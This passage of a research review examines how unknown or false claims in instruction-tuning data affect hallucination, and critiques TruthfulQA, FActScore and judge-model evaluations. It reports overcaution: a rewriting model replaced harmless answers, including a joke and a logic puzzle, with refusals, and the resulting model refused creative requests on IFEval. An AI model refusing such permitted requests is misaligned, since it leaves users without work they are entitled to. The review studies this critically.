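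Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled test of unknown claims. They made three versions of the same training set, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. In the first version, the base model's knowledge covered every claim that required knowledge. It covered half of such claims in the second version and none in the third.

| Known claims in training | WildHalu: share supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: share supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: refusals |
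|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training on only known claims gave clearly better accuracy, but the model trained on half-known data was hardly more accurate than the one trained on entirely unknown claims. The harm therefore doesn't seem to grow in proportion to the share of unknown claims, unlike in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with short questions. Most of it must occur by the time half the claims are unknown, so a filter that leaves some unknown claims in could achieve little, although UNITcut's results suggest that an imperfect filter can still help.

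Each training set had the same number of refusals, but the number of biographies the models refused fell from 214 to 13 to 4. A likely reason is that the half-known data also trained the model to state many things it couldn't recall, so a lack of knowledge no longer distinguished the refusals from the answers. In Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment, the results also depended on which training questions had refusals as answers.

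Shorter training answers can't explain the advantage of known claims, because the fully known answers were the longest, averaging 16.5 claims versus 12.6 for the unknown ones. But Becker and colleagues didn't check how many of the claims were false. People's mistakes are probably more common among the claims a model can't recall, so false claims may explain part of the advantage. They also tested only one base model and one dataset.

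### Loss of detail

All three 7-billion-parameter models in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* wrote much less after training. Mistral's biographies went from 63 claims to about 10, and the share of true claims rose from 30% to 77%, so the number of true claims per biography fell from about 19 to 8. Mistral also refused 29% of the requests, up from 1%. When the researchers picked the training claims at random, the share of true claims still rose to 53%, so about half of the improvement didn't depend on which claims they kept.

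*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) lets developers choose how much detail to give up for accuracy. The base model writes several answers to each request, and a larger model checks each part of them against a reference. HALT then ranks the answers by accuracy and picks the one at a position the developer chooses. An answer ranked low has many errors, so little text is left once HALT deletes them, and training on such answers makes the model cautious. An answer ranked high keeps more of its text and makes the model less cautious. In math and code, where each step depends on earlier ones, HALT replaces everything from the first error onward with "Unsure from here".

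At its most cautious setting, HALT raised the share of correct statements and steps from 51% to 87% for a single Llama 3 70B model tuned on biographies, math, medicine and code. The model's answers were 53% as complete as those of a model tuned the ordinary way. That loss may be acceptable for medical questions, but it is a bigger problem for code because an unfinished program is of limited use.

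Rewriting can also damage examples that contain nothing unknown. GPT-5 mini replaced seven answers with refusals although it had found no unknown claims in them. One answered a simple logic puzzle about whether someone who hasn't eaten any food has eaten pizza. GPT-5 mini also refused a request for a funny joke. The trained model seems to have generalized from such cases. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, it refused 30 of 541 requests, mostly for jokes, poems and other creative writing. These refusals account for its entire drop in score on that test. Its average over four general benchmarks was 68.9, compared with 69.8 for ordinary tuning.

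### Cost

Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in API fees for the 3,468 examples, or about 1.3 cents each. At that rate, rewriting Alpaca's 52,000 examples would cost about $660, more than it cost to create them. The fees don't include the computation for the almost 400,000 short replies the base model also had to generate.

A new base model knows different things, so it requires new replies, checks and rewritten answers. But a developer could reuse the claims and questions, and producing those took about two thirds of the fee. Becker and colleagues think large datasets will need a cheaper test of knowledge, but the fee for a million examples would be about $13,000, which is little for a large developer, so the faults in the rewriting may be the greater obstacle. Self-distillation avoids the rewriting, but it doesn't teach a model when to refuse.

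### What developers say they do

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google filters the tuning data for its open Gemma models to remove certain personal information, unsafe or toxic answers, the model's mistaken statements about its own identity, and duplicates. The list doesn't include factual errors or claims that the base model can't recall. To reduce hallucinations, Google instead adds examples that encourage the model to attribute claims to the supplied text, hedge and refuse. It reports that this improves factuality scores without lowering others, but the description of the filtering gives no figures.

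The report on the first version, *Gemma* (2024), describes the same practice in nearly the same words as the Gemma 3 report and credits it to Google's Gemini models. These short descriptions may leave out steps, so Google may still check its training answers for errors. Google also trains Gemma 3 to imitate a larger, instruction-tuned teacher, which may have learned facts that the smaller models haven't.

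Some of the researchers who developed HALT worked at Meta or Anthropic, but their paper doesn't show that either company uses this kind of filtering for the models it releases.

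## What the benchmarks measure and what they miss

Researchers who disagree about hallucinated training answers have mostly used different tests. Zhou and colleagues, who hold that tuning mainly teaches form, relied heavily on ratings by crowd workers. Cho measured the harm from false answers largely with multiple-choice questions, and Gekhman and colleagues used short factual questions. The choice of test matters because a model that does well on one kind often doesn't do well on the others.

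Becker and colleagues ran both TruthfulQA and claim-by-claim checks on the five models they trained to compare original and rewritten answers.

| Training answers | TruthfulQA | WildHalu, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54.4 | 74.4 | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 54.2 | 74.4 | 33.4 |
| UNITcut | 52.6 | 79.4 | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 52.2 | 78.3 | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55.5 | 84.1 | 76.4 |

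UNITcut and Evidence Rewrite lowered the share of false claims in both kinds of long answer but scored 1.8 and 2.2 points below ordinary tuning on TruthfulQA. A developer using only TruthfulQA would have rejected both methods. The table is weak evidence that either method made the model more prone to misconceptions, because differences this small between single training runs could be chance. It is better evidence that TruthfulQA can miss a real reduction in false claims.

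### Myths and obscure facts

The likely reason is that the benchmarks ask different kinds of questions. Lin and colleagues looked for questions on which imitating human text leads to a false answer, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The pretraining data probably contains both this myth and its correction many times, and a model's score depends on which one it assigns a higher probability. A biography of a little-known archer depends on facts that may appear in that data once or never. Deleting unknown claims from the instruction-tuning data should help with the biography, but it has no obvious effect on the question about knuckles.

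*On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the questions have 7.6 reference answers on average, of which 4.12 are false. A model that gave every reference answer the same probability would score about 46. In the FANNO experiment, the untuned LLaMA 2 scored 39, the students trained on document-based answers about 43, and those trained on direct or cautious answers about 47. So even the best of the four training sets only brought the student to roughly the score of a model with no preference between true and false answers.

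### Style as a clue to the true answer

The best-known criticism of TruthfulQA is that a model can do well without reading the questions. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules, such as picking the option that differs most from the others, could in theory reach 79.6% on a multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The benchmark's creators responded in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* with a version that has one true and one false option per question. Nearly all models did better on it than on the old version, which suggests the extra options had not helped them much, and the creators concluded that past results were probably valid. These rules also require a model to see all the options at once. MC2 scores each answer separately, so this criticism hardly affects the scores above.

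A second problem is harder to dismiss because it lies in the individual answers, whose wording gives clues to whether they are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers in the new version, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on half of the answer pairs. On the other half, the model picked the true answer 83% of the time, also without seeing the questions.

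Negation is the strongest of the six clues. According to the web page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The difference is understandable, since the right response to a myth is often to deny it, but it means a change in phrasing alone can change the score.

Suppose the question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and the only reference answers are "No, coughing cannot stop a heart attack" and "Coughing can help stop a heart attack". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, it scores 40%. If tuning then doubles the probability of starting with "No" and changes nothing else, the score rises to 0.04 / 0.07, or 57%. The same change on a quarter of the questions would raise the total score by about 4 points, or slightly less because some false answers also start with a negation. The gap between direct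 and document-faithful answers in the FANNO experiment was 4.6 points.

Nobody has checked whether something like this caused the gap. Zhu and colleagues used requests that mostly called for plans and advice, so few of the training answers can have started with "No". Hedging and length are more plausible causes. The true reference answers tend to be longer and more hedged, and a teacher writing from memory may hedge more than one that keeps to a web page. A style effect would at least be consistent with the gap hardly appearing on the other three benchmarks.

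Style doesn't seem to decide which of two very different models scores higher. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs whose style most clearly revealed the correct answer, leaving 476 of 790, on which their classifier did little better than guessing. Fourteen language models ranked in nearly the same order on these pairs as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. Style might matter more when comparing copies of one model that differ only in their training answers. Scoring the four FANNO students on the 476 pairs would be an easy way to test this.

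Two other faults make absolute TruthfulQA scores less trustworthy, but they probably matter less here because they should affect students of the same base model about equally. *BenchMarker* (2026) found 47% of the TruthfulQA items word for word online and reports that such exposure tends to inflate scores. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that some reference answers are wrong or outdated.

### How refusals raise a FActScore

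Recall Rewrite's score of 76.4 on biographies counts its 252 refusals as perfect answers. If *r* is the share of requests refused and *m* the average score of the remaining answers, the reported score is

$$\text{score} = 100\,r + (1-r)\,m$$

With *r* = 252/500 and a score of 76.4, *m* is 52.4. The 56.2% of claims with support is a little higher because it pools all claims, which gives longer biographies more weight. The same calculation works for the other models that Becker and colleagues tested.

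| Model | Refusals | Score with refusals as perfect | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary tuning | 4 | 34.1 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, UNITcut | 3 | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, Recall Rewrite | 252 | 76.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, developers' finished model | 243 | 79.3 | 59.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B, developers' instruction tuning | 9 | 34.7 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, developers' finished model | 229 | 72.4 | 49.1 |

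Recall Rewrite's lead over ordinary tuning shrinks from 42 points to 19. A model could gain much of the 42-point lead without choosing its refusals well. If the ordinarily tuned model had refused for 252 people chosen at random, it would have scored 50.4 + 0.496 × 33.6, or about 67. That would close more than three quarters of the gap between its actual score of 34.1 and Recall Rewrite's 76.4.

Min and colleagues originally left refusals out of the average. This is fairer but still not neutral, because a model can raise its average by declining the hardest subjects. They acknowledge that a model may score higher by abstaining often or stating fewer facts. Among the people that both models wrote about, Recall Rewrite's lead was only 7 or 8 points. On WildHalu, where Recall Rewrite refused just 55 requests, most of its lead remains after the correction, at 82.1 against 74.3.

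One could instead give credit for the amount of correct information. *FactAlign* (2024) uses a measure called F1@K, which combines the share of claims that are true, *P*, with a form of recall:

$$R = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *S* is the number of true claims in an answer and *K* is the number a reader is assumed to want. A refusal scores zero, the same as an entirely invented answer. With *K* set to 20, a rough calculation from each model's averages on the biographies gives 47 for UNITcut, 42 for ordinary tuning and 27 for Recall Rewrite. So on the same answers, Recall Rewrite ranks first of the three by FActScore and last by F1@K. The rankings differ because the two metrics score refusals differently, and how much a refusal is worth depends on who will use the model.

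Neither measure checks whether the claims are about the same subject. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes the lives of two men named Dick Hanley, a football figure and a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each claim for one man or the other, so the paragraph can get a FActScore of 100% even though no single person fits the description.

### Faithfulness without factuality

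Instruction tuning in general can also affect faithfulness and factuality scores differently. Hong and colleagues compared seven tuned models with their base models on the Hallucinations Leaderboard. Faithfulness rose for five of them, by 0.8 to 5.3 points. Factuality rose for four, one of them by only 0.1 points. The average factuality gain of 1.1 points came entirely from Vicuna 7B, and the other six models lost about half a point on average.

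Hong and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between the two, but their scores are too broad to show this clearly. Their faithfulness score includes IFEval, an instruction-following test that needs no source document, and it rates summaries by the words they share with a reference summary. For Mistral 7B, the gain in faithfulness came mainly from instruction following and summarization, so the model could have become better at following directions without becoming much more faithful to sources.

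The faithfulness score also includes HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize hallucinated answers. Namjoo and colleagues found that the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a model could score very well by calling every long answer a hallucination. Some of the seven models also had further training after instruction tuning. The leaderboard is decent evidence that faithfulness and factuality can change separately, but it provides little evidence of which training answers are responsible.

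### Do judges and readers reward false detail?

Much of the support for the view that form matters most comes from win rates, so it matters whether judges notice false claims. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a judge model that preferred an answer with broad coverage even though it missed the main point of the request. The paper concludes that judges can mistake surface richness for substance, and also found them weak on medical answers. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists related biases, including higher scores for answers that cite authorities, even when the references are invented.

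*FactAlign* introduced a training method meant to improve factuality. It raised the number of factual claims in a 2-billion-parameter model's answers from 66.8 to 135.1, but the share that was correct rose only slightly, so the number of false claims per answer almost certainly rose too. Yet the model's score on MT-Bench, which a judge model grades, rose 29%. The answers may well have been more useful overall, but the score did not show the additional errors.

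Judges differ in how often they choose the longer answer. In *REPA* (2025), a study of Russian-language judges, one model did so up to 57% of the time, depending on the type of error, while two others did so less than 40% of the time. Judges can also grade more accurately when they have a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 grade a smaller model's answers to difficult math problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct grades, it scored 0.72 without reference answers and 0.98 with them. A multiple-choice version of the same problems scored only 0.26. Much of the trouble with judges may therefore come from having them grade answers without the information needed to verify them.

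People can also miss errors in fluent answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), examiners graded language models on the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals board. They remarked that one ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully" and worried that such fluency would fool less experienced lawyers. The examiners were experts and caught the errors, but the crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' study often rated a much less accurate model as highly as ChatGPT. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), which examines how the length of an answer affects people's ability to spot errors, warns that explanations can inflate trust. A win rate is probably best read as a measure of how helpful an answer seems to someone who doesn't check it.

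### Measures for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of direct, cautious, document-faithful and adaptive answers would need several training runs for each set, and at least these measures for every student:

- The numbers of true claims, false claims and refusals in long answers, reported separately, both for all requests and for those that every student answered. Length needs attention too, since several studies cited in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found more errors later in long answers, though one found no such effect for longer descriptions.
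- Accuracy and refusals on short questions, sorted by whether the base model could answer them before tuning, along with questions that nobody can answer. This would separate lost knowledge from guessing and from needless caution. Short questions can't replace the long answers, because a model may state a fact correctly in one form and wrongly in the other, the problem that *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) investigates.
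- The share of claims that a supplied document supports, with some documents that lack the answer and some that are wrong.
- Written answers to the TruthfulQA questions, graded against the reference answers. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) found that judge models agree with people more closely than multiple-choice scores do. The grades should cover informativeness as well as truth, because "No comment" counts as true. In Lin and colleagues' original test, the best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.
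- Win rates with a correction for length, as a measure of general quality only.

Researchers would also have to measure the length of the training answers and count the claims that are false, ungrounded or unknown to the student. Without those figures, even perfect tests of the students could show which training set worked best but not why.
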